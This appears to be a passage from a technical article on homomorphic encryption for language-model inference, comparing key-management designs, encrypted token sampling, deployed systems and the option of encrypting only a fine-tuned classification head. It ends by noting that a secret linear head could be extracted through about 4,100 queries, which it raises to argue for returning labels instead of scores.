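| What the key holder helps to decrypt | Each way, per token | Each way, for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All scores, one per slot | 2.3 MB | 2.3 GB |
| All scores, two per slot | 1.15 MB | 1.15 GB |
| The chosen token, 65,536 coefficients | 0.57 MB | 0.57 GB |
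| The chosen token, 4,096 coefficients | 36 KB | 36 MB |
| The whole answer at the end, 4,096 coefficients | none until the end | 36 KB |

The ring switch needs one more conversion key, from the long key to a short one. A malicious host could also use this conversion key to move encrypted weights to the short key, so the owner has to guard the short key as carefully as the long one.

### Choosing the next token under encryption

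Choosing a token means comparing scores, and the polynomials that approximate comparisons use up many levels. Even so, MOAI finds the highest of 128,256 scores in 2.5 seconds on a GPU, compared with 24 seconds for each of the model's 32 layers. The 2.5 seconds is an average over a batch of inputs, so a single user would wait longer.

Always picking the highest-scoring token gives the same answer every time. Chat services usually draw the next token at random instead, with likelier tokens coming up more often. One way is to add up the probabilities until the total passes a random number between 0 and 1. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the running totals are 0.5, 0.8 and 1. A random number of 0.6 falls between the first two totals, so the second token is chosen. Lim and colleagues describe two systems that do this under encryption, and say that one of them, Hyperion, takes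 substantially less computation than finding the highest score.

If the host could choose each token and look up its embedding under encryption, it could generate the whole answer alone and contact the key holders once at the end. That would change who has to be online more than any improvement in the decryption protocols would. Lim and colleagues say that no system yet combines encrypted sampling, an encrypted cache and an encrypted embedding table, and they consider private text generation from start to finish an open problem.

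The host would also not be able to tell when the answer is complete, because the token that marks the end would be encrypted like the others. It would have to generate a fixed number of tokens every time. With a limit of 1,000 tokens and 33 seconds per token, even a one-word answer would take about nine hours.

### What happens when a key holder is away?

Until then, somebody has to take part in decrypting every token. The next table compares the designs for a service in which the user sees each token, re-encrypts it and sends it back to the host. The second column shows the host's work relative to running the same encrypted weights under one key.

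| Design | Extra work for the host | One-way messages per token | If a key holder is away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner holds the only key | none | 3 | the service stops |
| Host holds a conversion key for each user | one conversion per ciphertext | 2 | the service continues |
| Owner and user hold separate keys | multiplications about 3 times slower, rotations 2 times | 3 | the service stops |
| Any three of a committee of five | none | 4 | the service continues with up to two members away |
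| Committee for the weights, separate key for each user | as with two separate keys | 4 | the service continues with up to two members away |

The designs need different numbers of messages per token, but the difference hardly matters at present. If each message takes 50 milliseconds, the slowest design adds 0.2 seconds to a token that takes 33 seconds to compute. The difference would matter a great deal for a fast model, because three messages per token would limit the service to fewer than seven tokens per second, however fast the host is.

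The extra work in the two-key design matters more because it multiplies an amount of computation that is already far too high. A threshold key avoids the extra work, but users have to accept that a committee could read their prompts.

Slow generation also makes it more likely that a key holder will go offline before an answer is finished. At 33 seconds per token, a 1,000-token answer needs the key holders for more than nine hours. A committee can replace a member whose server restarts during that time, but if an owner holds a required key, the answer pauses when the owner's server restarts. The host can keep the encrypted cache and continue from the last token once the owner returns.

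### What is in use?

Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that homomorphic encryption was not ready for AI inference, and the GPU results of 2026 don't change that. By the two companies' account, the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, while the encrypted ones have at most 8 billion. Al Badawi and colleagues still consider encrypted inference, even with plaintext weights, impractical for many uses where a person waits for the answer.

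Zama leaves the weights unencrypted because of the slow multiplications, what users can learn from a model's answers, and a problem with keys. If the weights were encrypted, they would be under a different key from the prompts, but the user should be able to read the output with their own key alone. Multi-key encryption does not allow that, since the owner still has to make a decryption share. For a language model, the slow multiplications are a more serious problem than the keys.

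Companies do offer encrypted inference, but of the usual kind, with plaintext weights. The hardware designer Cornami (2025) announced with the startup DESILO that they had deployed a language model running on encrypted data. According to CybersecAsia's *DESILO and Cornami launch encrypted AI model that balances privacy and performance*, Cornami's chief scientist, Craig Gentry, credited the model's speed to products of plaintext and encrypted matrices, which he said affect more than 90% of the computation. A system that depends on such products almost certainly has plaintext weights. Firms that want to protect both weights and prompts now tend to use sealed processors. Lim and colleagues name Duality Technologies, NEAR.AI and Tinfoil as examples.

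Some blockchains keep balances encrypted and use threshold decryption, in which a committee decrypts the results. Each transaction gives the committee only a few small, exact numbers to decrypt, which suits the fast protocols for exact schemes. A language model run in CKKS would give it thousands of approximate scores for every token.

None of the language-model systems compared here encrypts the whole model. *Felid* (2026), a system for fine-tuning on encrypted data, encrypts the weights of only the classification head, the last few layers, which turn the model's internal numbers into a label. The host multiplies encrypted data by encrypted weights only in those layers.

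The same division could make encrypted weights practical for a company that adapts a public model and wants to hide only its own additions. The host would run the public layers with plaintext weights, and the user could look up embeddings in the public table as usual. Only the last step would multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts, and the owner or a committee would help decrypt one label per document instead of many tokens. A hospital or law firm sorting documents overnight might accept a wait of a minute per document.

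But a user can easily steal a single secret layer through its answers. The user can run the public layers themselves to get the 4,096 numbers that go into the head for any document. If the head only multiplies and adds, each exact score then gives one linear equation in the secret weights, and about 4,100 documents are enough to solve for the whole head. The owner would therefore have to return labels instead of scores.
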